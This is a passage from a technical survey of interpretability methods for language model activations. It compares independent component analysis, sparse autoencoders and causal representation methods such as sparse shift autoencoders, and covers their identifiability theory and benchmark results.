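To find out how many components are interpretable, Liu and Han randomly sampled 50 converged components from each model. For each component, expert annotators read the text with the strongest scores, proposed a label, and tested it on new sentences. On the "after" component, a sentence about playing outside after finishing homework scored −22.4. Replacing "after" with "when" changed the score to −1.0. Another component responded strongly to advice about fighting a dragon in a video game (21.5) but not to a similarly worded sentence about dinner (0.2).

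Of the 150 components, 127 received a label with high confidence, eight with medium confidence and seven with low confidence. The other eight remained unclear. A second expert then wrote new test sentences for the 127 high-confidence labels and judged 121 of the labels supported and the other six partly supported.

These are good results, but the second expert knew the original labels, and the study did not test SAE features or random directions the same way. The study therefore shows that most of the sampled components can be labelled, but not that ICA produces more interpretable directions than other methods.

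Many of the labels are also simple. The annotators assigned a type to 143 components, and 98 of these were for words, short phrases or surface forms such as initial letters. Others respond to broader patterns. One component in Gemma responds when the text refers back to one of two alternatives just introduced, and one in Qwen responds to descriptions of clinical study protocols.

Liu and Han measured how much context a component needs by feeding the model only the last few tokens of a text that strongly activated the component. They recorded the shortest ending for which the component kept its sign and stayed among the 15 strongest. Components with higher kurtosis tended to need less context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. So the least Gaussian components are often the easiest to label from a few examples, but they may also be the least useful for understanding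 how the model processes longer passages.

Liu and Han used a paragraph in which "bank" appears twice as a financial institution and twice as the side of a river. All four occurrences begin with the same embedding, but their strongest components differ in later layers. The first river "bank" activates components for water, places and sitting. The second, in "a bank of earth", still activates financial components. The model has not yet processed "of earth" when it reaches "bank", and the preceding phrase mentions accounts and vaults. Any label for a component has to take account of the text the model had processed at that point.

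### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

SAEs can learn many more features than ICA but take much more computing power to train. Liu and Han cite Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Training it took 4 to 16 billion tokens per SAE and more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Liu and Han propose running ICA first, since it takes less computing power and can help researchers decide where an SAE is worth training.

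Liu and Han compared the methods on two tests from SAEBench, a standard set of SAE benchmarks. The first is sparse probing, which measures how well a few features predict a property of a text, such as whether a news article is about world affairs. The benchmark selects the k features that best separate the two classes in the training data, trains a linear classifier on them, and measures its accuracy on new texts. Since both positive and negative scores on an ICA component can be meaningful, they counted them as two features.

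On average across eight data sets and two layers per model, ICA was competitive with the public SAEs and consistently better than principal component analysis. It also beat *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, which builds its dictionary from sampled activations and takes about 1% of the time needed to train an SAE. In one layer of Gemma, ICA did better than smaller SAE dictionaries, which suggests that it does well with few features not simply because it has a smaller set to choose from.

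The second test, targeted probe perturbation, measures whether removing a few features affects one property without disturbing others. It uses a separate classifier for each class of text. For each class, it sets the N most relevant features to zero, rebuilds the activation, and compares the effect on that class's classifier with the effect on the others.

ICA did better than the public SAEs at small and medium values of N in all three models. Its first few components had large effects on the intended classifier and comparatively small effects on the others. At larger N, the SAEs caught up and sometimes overtook it. *Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations*, the project's web page, notes that side effects had increased by N = 500, when ICA had used much of its limited set of components. Even a full ICA fit of Gemma has only 4,608 one-sided features, so 500 is 11% of them, but only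 about 3% of a 16,000-entry SAE dictionary.

Removing N ICA components may change a text's representation more than removing N SAE features, because an ICA component is often active across several related tokens, whereas an SAE feature is usually active at one token or a short span. This would help ICA most when N is small. Liu and Han also cite David Chanin's audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), for the warning that results on this test can depend on the benchmark's settings.

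ICA and SAEs find some of the same directions. For each ICA component, Liu and Han found the SAE direction with the highest absolute cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The table shows the lowest, middle and highest values among the components in their random sample.

| Model | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
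| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space, a random direction typically has a similarity of about 0.09 with the nearest of 16,000 other random directions. The middle values are therefore well above chance, while the lowest is about at chance level. The "after" component has a similarity of only 0.44 with its nearest SAE feature, yet that feature is the SAE's most active one on the component's strongest example. In the three lowest cases, the nearest SAE feature was inactive. Such a component could be something the SAE missed, a blend of several SAE features, or noise.

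All this evidence comes from the group that developed ICA Lens, and no independent group appears to have replicated it. The closest independent result comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who found that ICA, even with a standard program, was the best alternative to SAEs, though it usually performed worse than SAEs.

### Too few components for the features

Standard ICA finds at most one component per dimension, or 768 per layer in GPT-2 Small. If the superposition hypothesis is right and features greatly outnumber dimensions, even a perfectly converged fit must leave out most features or blend them together. Liu and Han suggest overcomplete ICA as a next step, but it is harder to estimate reliably, and interpretability researchers have mostly used SAEs instead.

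### Related concepts are not independent

Real concepts are not independent. A text about banks is more likely than other texts to mention money, and words for royalty often also indicate gender. ICA components of embeddings aren't completely independent either. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) focuses on the dependence that remains between them.

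FastICA forces its outputs to be uncorrelated, so it can't exactly recover correlated concepts. If two concepts, z1 and z2, have a correlation of 0.8, two uncorrelated outputs can reach a mean correlation coefficient (MCC) of at most 0.89. At that maximum, the output for z1 is 1.49·z1 − 0.75·z2, which subtracts a substantial amount of z2.

ICA may not find even this compromise, since it looks for independent quantities rather than the closest match to each concept. Suppose that z2 = 0.8·z1 + e2, where z1 and e2 are independent and non-Gaussian, and both concepts have variance one. ICA would ideally return z1 and the disturbance e2, as in the earlier causal models. But e2 has a correlation of only 0.6 with z2. An annotator might still give the component the second concept's name, because its strongest examples would probably involve that concept. The component would measure how much more of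 the second concept is present than expected from z1.

### From a non-Gaussian direction to a causal effect

Non-Gaussianity describes only how activations are distributed, so it doesn't show how the model uses them. The earlier experiments on BERT suggest that even an accurately labelled component may represent a property that the model barely uses.

Targeted probe perturbation goes further than labelling because it changes the activation. However, it measures the effect on classifiers trained to read that activation, which may differ from the effect on the model's own predictions. Cunningham and colleagues measured the effect on predictions for SAE features. They replaced some of a sentence's features with those from a version containing a different name, then checked how close the model's predictions came to its predictions for that version. They compared SAEs with principal components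 in this test, but not with ICA.

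## Recovering more features than dimensions with sparse dictionaries

When a layer has more features than dimensions, recovering them all is a source separation problem with more sources than sensors, which standard ICA can't solve. If 4,096 features share a 768-dimensional layer, each activation gives 768 equations for 4,096 unknown strengths. Sparse dictionary methods choose among the infinitely many solutions by assuming that only a few features are active at a time, whereas ICA relies on independence.

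The model is x = Dz, where the columns of the dictionary D are the feature directions and the code z lists the features' strengths. A code is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are nonzero. Sparse coding means finding z when D is known. Dictionary learning means finding both D and the codes from activations alone, so it is a form of blind source separation.

### Three features in two dimensions

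Suppose that a layer has two dimensions and three features, with directions

d1 = (1, 0)
d2 = (½, √3/2)
d3 = (−½, √3/2).

If only one feature is active at a time, every activation lies on one of three lines through the origin. The line shows which feature is active, and the position along it shows how strongly.

This fails with two active features, because d1 + d3 = d2. The activation (½, √3/2) could come from feature 2 alone or from features 1 and 3 together. A method that minimizes the number of active features will return feature 2, even when features 1 and 3 produced the activation. Other activations have several equally sparse codes. For example, d1 + d2, 2d1 + d3 and 2d2 − d3 all equal (3/2, √3/2).

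The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. Any two of these directions are independent but all three are dependent, so the spark is 3. If two different k-sparse codes gave the same activation, their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries, and D would map it to zero. Some set of at most 2k columns would then be dependent, which is impossible if

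spark(D) > 2k.

Under this condition, every activation has at most one k-sparse code. The example meets the condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2. In m dimensions, any m + 1 columns are dependent, so k can be at most m/2. A layer with 768 dimensions could therefore have up to 384 features active at once, however many features the dictionary contains.

Knowing the signs of the strengths can help. Reversing d2 leaves the spark at 3, but puts the directions 120° apart. If strengths can't be negative and at most two features are active, each activation has only one code, because the three pairs of directions cover separate sectors of the plane. Shi and colleagues point out that this arrangement still fails when all three features are active. If their strengths are equal, their contributions cancel, giving the same zero activation as when no features are active.

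### Noise and the search for a sparse code

The spark condition ignores noise. Two directions one degree apart are linearly independent, but a tiny error in the activation could change which feature seems to be active. A stronger condition is the restricted isometry property (RIP). It requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most a given number of nonzero entries, where ‖z‖ is the length of z. A small δ means that any small set of columns is nearly perpendicular.

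If the property holds for 2k entries with δ below 1, and two k-sparse codes each rebuild the same activation to within a distance ε, then the rebuilt activations are at most 2ε apart and the codes are at most 2ε/√(1 − δ) apart. In the example, δ is 0.5 for pairs of directions, so one-feature codes are at most about 2.8ε apart. For all three directions together, δ is 1, and the distance between codes has no limit.

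Checking the property in a large dictionary is impractical, since 4,096 directions contain more than 10⁹⁶ sets of 40. Finding the sparsest code is also hard in general, so practical methods use approximations. Orthogonal matching pursuit picks the direction that best matches the activation, refits the strengths of all the directions picked so far, subtracts their combined contribution, and repeats on what is left. Basis pursuit finds the code with the smallest sum of absolute strengths among those that reproduce the activation exactly. The Lasso, its counterpart for noisy data, minimises the squared error plus a penalty on that sum.

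Basis pursuit provably finds the correct code if the dictionary satisfies a suitable restricted isometry property (RIP). According to Shi and colleagues, with a well-chosen dictionary it needs a number of dimensions proportional to k·log(d/k) to recover k active features out of d. A single linear readout that works for every combination of active features needs a number of dimensions that grows almost as fast as k².

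They also give a small example of the advantage of nonlinear methods. Two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions, and each is independently on with probability p. A nonlinear readout can take the positive part of the activation as the first feature and the negative part as the second, which fails only when both are on. At p = 0.01, this readout explains 99% of each feature's variance, while the best linear readout explains 50%.

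### How a sparse autoencoder works

Classical dictionary learning alternates between finding codes and updating the dictionary, which is too slow for billions of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the search for each code with one quick calculation. The TopK version works as follows:

1. Subtract a learned vector b from the activation x.
2. Multiply the result by an encoder matrix W, which gives one score per feature.
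3. Keep the k largest scores and set the rest to zero. This is the code z.
4. Rebuild the activation as Dz + b.
5. Adjust W, D and b to reduce the squared error, then repeat with new activations.

One can instead keep every positive score and penalise their sum, as the Lasso does, but the penalty also shrinks the strengths of features that are present. TopK avoids this shrinkage, though the analyst has to choose k.

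The encoder's quick calculation is less accurate than a search. To read feature 1 correctly in the three-feature example, the encoder would need a vector w with w·d1 = 1 and w·d2 = w·d3 = 0. No such vector exists, because d2 and d3 span the plane. Keeping only the largest scores removes interference from the features left out, but not between the features kept. If W is the transpose of D and features 1 and 2 both have strength 1, the scores are 1.5, 1.5 and 0, so the encoder picks the right features but overstates their strengths by 50%.

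### What the theory guarantees

In their Theorem 4.4, Zhou and Klindt apply the spark condition to a classifier whose labels depend on the latent variables z only through a smaller number of linear combinations, A\*z. The theorem assumes that

- at most k latent variables are active for any input
- spark(A\*) > 2k
- the layer has at least as many dimensions as there are independent combinations
- training reaches the global optimum.

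By the earlier theorem, the part of the activation that the readout uses then equals Az for some matrix A. The new proof shows that A and A\* send the same vectors to zero, so they have the same spark. As a result, z is the only k-sparse vector that A maps to this part of the activation. The theorem therefore guarantees that z is unique once A is known, but it does not guarantee that dictionary learning will find A.

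Their simulation had 16 latent variables, eight dimensions and 64 classes, with one, two or three latent variables active at a time. Given A, the Lasso recovered the latent variables almost perfectly, while a linear regression explained about half of their variance, which is the ratio of dimensions to latent variables. Without A, dictionary learning reached a mean correlation coefficient (MCC) of about 0.86 with one active variable, and the score fell considerably as more became active. The spark condition held in every case, so the difficulty was probably in finding the dictionary rather than ambiguity in the codes.

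*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a one-step encoder can return the wrong strengths even when it has the right directions. The paper's SAE uses one matrix for both encoding and decoding, keeps only positive scores, and has no bias or sparsity penalty. In one example, feature 1 has its own dimension, while features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions along another. If the true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, features 2 and 3 partly cancel, and the SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Feature 2, the strongest, now appears weaker than feature 1.

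In another example, three feature directions are 120° apart, and the encoder turns strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 into 0.3, 0 and 0. Part of this error comes from the encoder. Strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same activation, so a better search could still have detected the second feature.

The SAE provably recovers the features if they are so sparse that two are almost never active together, and if no two feature directions have a positive inner product. The second condition is restrictive because at most 2m directions in m dimensions can meet it, and many researchers expect far more features than that. The SAE also has no sparsity penalty, so with 2m hidden units it can rebuild every activation perfectly by using any m perpendicular axes in both directions. The true directions are then at best one of many optimal solutions.

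As a remedy, Cui and colleagues give less weight in the reconstruction error to dimensions where more features overlap, estimating overlap roughly from variance. On the language model Pythia-160M, this raised automated interpretability scores by an average of 3.8 percentage points across 12 layers. However, such scores are weak evidence that an SAE has recovered the true features. In experiments by Korznikov and colleagues (2026), described by Shi and colleagues, SAEs with part of their weights frozen at random values or held close to them scored 0.87 on a similar test, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

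Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, offer a guarantee for finding the dictionary itself. They model activations as sparse, non-negative combinations of unknown features, which may outnumber the dimensions. Their method controls how often each hidden unit is active by changing its bias, a constant added to its score. The practical version, Group Bias Adaptation, works as follows:

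1. Divide the hidden units into groups with different target frequencies, such as 10%, 5% and 2.5%, so that some can specialise in rare features.
2. Train the weights to reduce the reconstruction error while keeping the biases fixed.
3. Every 50 steps, measure how often each unit has been active.
4. Lower the bias of units that exceed their target, and raise the bias of units that are almost never active.

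They prove that a simplified version recovers every feature if the data follow their model and meet certain further conditions. On language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the practical version balanced error and sparsity as well as TopK did, and its features were more consistent between runs. It is unknown whether real activations follow the model assumed in the proof, so the proof doesn't show that these consistent features are the true ones.

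### Different runs, different features

The true features of a language model are unknown, but researchers can train an SAE twice and compare the results. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. Song and colleagues argued the same year that the directions found by TopK SAEs can be fairly stable. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) measured the stability of both the directions and the codes.

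TopK SAEs were trained from different random starts on activations from one layer of Pythia-160M and one layer of DINOv2, a vision model. Both layers had 768 dimensions, and each SAE had 4,096 features, 40 of them active at a time. After features from two runs were matched one-to-one, the average cosine similarity between their directions was 0.81 for Pythia and 0.84 for DINOv2. The runs agreed less well on which features were active on a given input. The number active in both runs, divided by the number active in at least one, averaged 0.40 for Pythia and 0.52 for DINOv2, so the two runs shared roughly 23 and 27 of their 40 active features, respectively.

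Some of this disagreement may be harmless. Nelson and colleagues mention limited capacity as a possible cause. If a layer has more features than the dictionary has entries, two runs could learn different subsets of the true features. A researcher who studied only one run would then have an incomplete list rather than a false one.

But codes can differ even when the dictionaries are identical. In the three-feature example, one encoder could turn (3/2, √3/2) into d1 + d2 and another into 2d1 + d3, both with no error. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, every sparse encoder can be replaced by another that reconstructs the activations equally well with different active features. The dictionary in their proof is artificial, because all its directions lie in a space of only k dimensions. The theorem therefore shows that stable directions do not guarantee stable codes, but it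 does not show how often trained SAEs have this problem.

### Three causes of instability

Nelson and colleagues identify three causes of instability and change the SAE to address each one.

TopK normally allows only positive strengths, so a dictionary may contain separate entries for a direction and its opposite. This wastes entries and makes the features harder to identify. Zhu and colleagues proposed AbsTopK in 2025. It keeps the k scores with the largest absolute values, so one entry can represent both directions.

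The second is overlap between features that are active together. For each input, the modified SAE takes the 80 features with the largest scores in absolute value, twice the number it will keep. It computes the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between these features' directions and penalises their average squared distance from 1. The penalty is zero if the directions are perpendicular. It covers only combinations that arise in the data, since checking every combination would be impossible.

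The third is the one-step encoder. The replacement starts from z = 0 and applies

z ← AbsTopK(Sz + W(x − b))

five times. The learned matrix S lets the selected features correct one another's scores, which a single step can't do. The researchers call the SAE with the first two changes iSAE, for identifiable SAE, and the version with all three iSAE-ME.

They prove that two such SAEs have nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign, under three main conditions. Reconstruction must be nearly perfect, the RIP must hold for combinations that arise in the data, and each feature must vary enough in strength and in which other features appear with it. While formalising the proof in the proof checker Lean, they found that one of their original assumptions was too weak and replaced it.

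Real SAEs may not meet these conditions. The penalty is an average, whereas the RIP depends on the worst eigenvalue. A set of 80 directions with an exact linear dependence can have a penalty of only 0.013, below the 0.11 to 0.18 measured on Pythia. Reconstruction was also far from perfect, with squared errors of 0.15 to 0.18 for activations of length one.

In the table, shared activity is the overlap, defined above, between active features, and code difference is the distance between matched codes relative to their average length. The synthetic data came from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions.

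| Data and method | Squared error | Similarity of directions | Shared activity | Code difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.882 |
| Synthetic, iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.020 |
| Pythia, TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.492 |
| Pythia, AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.212 |
| Pythia, iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.256 |
| Pythia, iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.297 |
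| DINOv2, TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 | 0.442 |
| DINOv2, AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.424 |
| DINOv2, iSAE | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 | 0.372 |
| DINOv2, iSAE-ME | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 | 0.451 |

On the synthetic data, the full version was almost perfectly stable, though its shared activity fell to 0.87 when the true directions were clustered instead of spread evenly. On real activations from Pythia, allowing negative strengths helped most, and adding the penalty reduced that gain. On DINOv2, however, the penalty gave the most stable codes. The five-step encoder rebuilt real activations most accurately but had less shared activity than plain TopK. No version improved on TopK in both reconstruction accuracy and shared activity on real data. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining instability comes mainly from the difficulty of training.

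The penalty made Pythia's dictionaries better suited to sparse coding. When the researchers replaced the SAEs' encoders with orthogonal matching pursuit on the same dictionaries, shared activity was 0.40 for AbsTopK and 0.47 for iSAE. Both figures are lower than those from the original encoders, so a more thorough search did not make the codes more consistent.

### Correlated features and the wrong number of active features

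Suppose two features have perpendicular unit directions u and v, both have strength 1 when active, and the second occurs only with the first. The activations are then u and u + v. An SAE with two dictionary entries and k = 1 can't rebuild u + v from the true directions. It makes no error if its entries are u and the blend (u + v)/√2, so training will favour the blend.

With k = 2, both dictionaries fit perfectly. A penalty on the sum of the strengths would still favour the blend, because the strengths for u + v sum to 2 with the true directions and √2 with the blend. ICA tends to make the opposite mistake when concepts are correlated, subtracting from one concept the part that can be predicted from the other.

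A standard TopK SAE with k = 2 would benefit from data in which the second feature, v, sometimes occurs alone, because no positive combination of u and the blend gives v. But AbsTopK can write v as √2 times the blend minus u, so it would still fit this data perfectly with the wrong dictionary. Allowing negative strengths may therefore make codes more stable but remove information that could have identified the features.

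Too large a k also makes the directions harder to identify. If strengths can be negative, any two non-parallel directions in a plane can reconstruct every activation in it with k = 2, so the reconstruction error is the same whether or not the directions are correct. In 2026 experiments by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, cited by Shi and colleagues, SAEs with too few active features mixed correlated features, and those with too many could learn other mixtures. In another test with known features, Chanin found that the directions were most accurate at one sparsity level and the patterns of activity at another, so there may be no single best k.

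An SAE can reconstruct its inputs well but recover few of the true features, even if the features are uncorrelated and the sparsity level is right. Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and trained SAEs with 3,200 dictionary entries. When all features were equally common, two widely used types of SAE, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, explained about 67% of the variance, but only three of the true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with a dictionary entry. Plain TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions in the same setting. When some features were much more common than others, recovery ranged from 7% to 43% across the types tested.

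### What a stable dictionary would show

If repeated runs gave the same directions and codes, the result would depend largely on the data and the training method, not the random start. Researchers could then compare results between studies and reuse a feature's label from one run to the next. But the features could still be wrong. With k = 1, every run on the correlated features above could return the same blend. Similarly, principal component analysis usually gives the same directions every time, but they are generally mixtures of the sources.

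Changing the dictionary size, the text or k is therefore a stricter test than changing the random seed. A blend that exists only because k is too small may separate when k increases. A feature that persists through these changes is less likely to result from one particular setting, although a correlation present in all the text could still produce the same blend each time.

Because the true features are unknown, Nelson and colleagues define identifiability as agreement between runs. They say that meeting their condition does not show that an SAE has recovered the process that generated the data, or that its features will remain stable on other kinds of data. Agreement between runs also does not show that the network uses a feature, since two runs could find the same direction even if it has no effect on the network's output.

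## Finding features that influence one another

Concepts in text depend on one another. A court ruling that mentions an appeal will probably state later whether the court affirmed the earlier decision. Such dependence can cause both ICA and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find the wrong features. Three recent methods allow for this dependence by using how concepts change between two texts, between two kinds of model behaviour, or from one token to the next.

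### Pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, train an autoencoder on differences between activations. They assume that an activation is x = Az, where z lists the strengths of the concepts in the text. For a pair of texts,

x̃ − x = A(z̃ − z),

so every concept that the texts share drops out. The phrases "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" involve five concepts each but differ in only three. The analyst doesn't need to know which three.

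Subtraction also makes superposition less of a problem, because only the concepts that change in at least one pair matter. The columns of A for those concepts have to be linearly independent, so there can't be more of these concepts than dimensions.

Sparsity then separates the concepts. Suppose that half the pairs change only the first concept, with direction d1, and half change only the second, with direction d2. A dictionary of d1 and d2 needs one nonzero entry per pair. With d1 and d1 + d2 instead, a change of b·d2 becomes b(d1 + d2) − b·d1, and the average rises to 1.5 entries. Joshi and colleagues prove that the sparsest code that rebuilds every difference gives the concept changes up to permutation and scaling, if

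- for any two concepts, some pairs change the first without the second and others the second without the first
- the sizes of the changes vary continuously.

The concepts can be correlated, and all but one can change in every pair. The first condition is important, however, because if gender sometimes changes alone but profession never changes without it, the direction for profession could contain any amount of gender.

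The procedure is short:

1. Run the model on both texts and subtract one final-layer activation from the other, using the last token of each text.
2. Encode the difference with one linear map and rebuild it with another.
3. Reduce the squared error while keeping the average sum of the code's absolute entries below a limit.
4. Take each column of the second map as a concept's direction. To name the concept, add the column to an activation and see how the generated text changes.

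The proof limits the number of nonzero entries instead of their sum, and sets the limit to the true average number of changed concepts, which an analyst wouldn't know.

The table gives the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) on activations from Gemma 2 2B. The first four data sets consist of simple word pairs, and the last four are real-world data sets. The probe is a linear classifier trained with concept labels, which the other two methods don't use.

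| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Gemma Scope SAE | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language changes | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gender changes | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Two concepts, one or both change | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Two correlated concepts, one changes | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

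The advantage is largest for correlated concepts, as the theory predicts. On the real-world data, the labelled probe did better every time, and the lead over Gemma Scope on refusal is smaller than the variation between training runs.

When only one concept changes, the MCC measures only whether some entry of the code tracks it. The autoencoders also had as many code entries as the layer has dimensions, far more than the number of concepts that change in the word pairs. The MCC does not count the unmatched entries. In a separate test, using more entries than changing concepts lowered the MCC substantially but made steering more accurate.

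The limit on the number of changing concepts is probably the assumption most likely to fail. Joshi and colleagues suggest pairing prompts at random from a data set. In a varied collection, almost every concept would change in some pair, so there could again be more changing concepts than dimensions.

Two-valued concepts, such as whether a text is in English or French, also violate the continuity condition. Suppose 20% of differences equal d1, 20% equal d2 and 60% equal d1 + d2. Writing a difference in terms of the true directions takes 1.6 nonzero entries on average, while using d1 and the blend d1 + d2 takes only 1.2, so the method would select the blend. In their 2026 paper on interpretability claims, Joshi and colleagues say the practical question is whether such assumptions hold in deployment and whether the remaining ambiguity is acceptable for the task.

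### Concepts that separate a model's behaviours

In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues look only for concepts that affect a chosen behaviour. In their example, a language model reads a short biography and judges whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It tends to answer yes for lawyers and no for painters. For accountants, it is more likely to answer yes if the person is a man. This gives four classes of behaviour, which depend on two concepts, occupation and gender.

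A concept is the causal differentiating concept between two classes if changing it is both sufficient and necessary to move an input from one class to the other. More precisely, copying the concept's value from an input in the other class changes the behaviour to that class for some inputs, and copying any other single concept never does. In the example, gender separates the two middle classes, and occupation separates the highest class from the lowest.

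The method assumes that every concept plays this role for some pair of classes. It also assumes that the probability of class c is proportional to exp(w_c·z), where w_c is a list of weights. By the same argument about log-ratios as for a softmax readout, a representation that predicts the classes perfectly is then a linear mixture of the concepts, plus a constant. The assumption that one concept is enough to change the class serves to undo the mixture. The algorithm is as follows:

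1. Sort prompts into classes by the model's behaviour, for example by clustering its output probabilities.
2. Pass each final-layer activation through a small network with one output per concept.
3. Train this network together with a log-linear classifier that predicts the class from its outputs.
4. For each pair of classes, guess a shift that changes only one output. Sample inputs from both classes, find the two inputs whose outputs differ most nearly by that shift, and reduce the remaining error.
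5. Require the shifts to cover all the outputs between them.

Step 4 requires only one matching pair of inputs, which is a strong constraint if each class consists of a few tight clusters. But if the classes are broad regions, almost any direction from one region to the other will have some pair of inputs that differs along it, so wrongly rotated outputs could also satisfy the constraint.

In simulations with two or three concepts, the MCC was between 0.89 and 0.99, compared with 0.60 to 0.86 for versions without step 4. Goyal and colleagues then used real biographies and activations from language models, but simulated the salary judgements so that they depended only on gender and occupation level. The MCC was 0.85 for DistilBERT, 0.79 for Qwen-7B and 0.81 for Llama 3.1 8B. Without step 4, the best scores were 0.32, 0.69 and 0.54.

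They also compared the method with public SAEs for Llama. They scored each feature on how far it captured only one concept, with 1 as the best score. Their method scored 0.86. The two SAE features that best predicted behaviour scored at most 0.49 in any layer, and even features chosen using the true concept labels reached only 0.76. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs were at a disadvantage because their training did not involve the behaviour. The result supports using a specialised method when the behaviour of interest is known in advance.

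A case study examined a real behaviour, refusal, in Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts were harmful, harmless, or harmless but similar to harmful ones. The researchers grouped the prompts into three classes by refusal probability and trained a network with two outputs. The three kinds of prompt formed separate clusters that differed along the axes, which the researchers interpreted as harmfulness and topic.

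The method did not use the prompt types, so the clusters are informative. Their alignment with the axes is uninformative because a linear map can turn any three points that aren't on one line into the corners of a right-angled triangle with two sides along the axes. The labels "harmfulness" and "topic" remain guesses without known concepts to compare them with.

The assumption that changing one concept is enough seems the most fragile. A model might refuse only when a request is both dangerous and specific, and answer only when it is neither. Changing one concept would then never move a prompt from one of those classes to the other. Goyal and colleagues say that the assumption is hard to verify on real data. Their training procedure never changes an activation inside the language model, so it can't show that the model would behave differently if a recovered concept changed.

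### Influences within and between tokens

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, model the influences between features explicitly. For the activation x(t) at token t, they assume

x(t) = Az(t)
z(t) = Mz(t) + B₁z(t − 1) + … + B_L z(t − L) + e(t).

The matrix M holds effects between features at the same token, and each B matrix holds effects from an earlier token. The disturbances e(t) are independent of one another and over time, and at most one is Gaussian. M must describe a graph without cycles.

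Other methods for such problems allow nonlinear effects but need far more memory. In the researchers' tests, IDOL ran out of memory above 200 dimensions and iCITRIS failed above 16, while the linear method ran with up to 1,024.

The covariances between activations at different tokens determine how each activation depends on earlier ones, and they determine the product A(I − M)⁻¹ up to a rotation. The non-Gaussian disturbances then determine the rotation up to order and sign. The basic theorem in Song and colleagues establishes nothing beyond this. For any invertible matrix S, replacing A by AS, I − M by (I − M)S and every B by BS gives the same activations. The order of the tokens therefore doesn't resolve the ambiguity that arises with hidden causal variables in a single environment.

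The researchers also state that the features are identifiable up to permutation and scaling if the estimated M is sparse and every feature with same-token effects has a target that no other feature affects. A small counterexample, not in their paper, shows that this isn't enough. Let the activations record two features directly, with

z1(t) = 0.9·z1(t − 1) + e1(t)
z2(t) = z1(t) + 0.5·z2(t − 1) + e2(t).

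Now replace the second feature by u(t) = z2(t) − z1(t). Substituting gives

u(t) = 0.5·z1(t − 1) + 0.5·u(t − 1) + e2(t).

The new model has no same-token effects, so its M is as sparse as possible, but its second feature is a mixture of the true ones. The absolute coefficients in M and the B matrices sum to 1.9 in the new model and 2.4 in the true one. The algorithm penalises this sum, so it would favour the wrong features. The proof appears to omit the case where effects in M cancel against the 1s on the diagonal of I − M.

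In practice, the method extends an SAE:

1. Record activations in the order of the tokens, without the shuffling that is usual in SAE training.
2. Encode each activation linearly, keep the largest entries of the code, and rebuild the activation linearly.
3. Estimate the disturbances by subtracting the effects of other features at the same token and of features at earlier tokens.
4. Reduce a weighted sum of the reconstruction error, the absolute disturbances and the absolute coefficients in M and the B matrices. Allow only entries below the diagonal in M.
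5. For each pair of features, report the largest effect across the time lags.

In a simulation with three features, the estimated effects closely matched the true ones, so the procedure can work even where the theory gives no guarantee. Other simulations had up to 1,024 features, each affecting the next with a strength of 0.5, and the MCC was about 0.9. Ignoring effects from earlier tokens, the MCC would still be about 0.87 if every output contained only the part of a feature that the previous feature didn't explain. An MCC of 0.9 is therefore weak evidence that the method separated the features.

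The main experiment used 50 million tokens of activations from Pythia-160M and modelled effects from up to 20 tokens earlier. On standard SAE benchmarks, the method did about as well as ordinary SAEs. To test whether it could find known relations, Song and colleagues chose text with predictable sequences, such as legal documents in which "APPEALS" comes before "AFFIRMED". They scored the method by dividing the coefficient for the expected relation by the standard deviation of all the coefficients. The scores were 19.95 for legal text, 8.63 for XML files and 2.66 for emails, compared with 0.54, 0.94 and 0.74 for a regression on ordinary SAE features. Part of this advantage may come from the penalty, which pushes most coefficients towards zero and so reduces the standard deviation.

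The strongest relations are plausible descriptions of text. Features for nationalities, such as "Japanese", have an effect of 0.81 on features for the nouns that follow them. Features for words from official contexts have an effect of 0.99 on features for formal verbs such as "deny" and "order".

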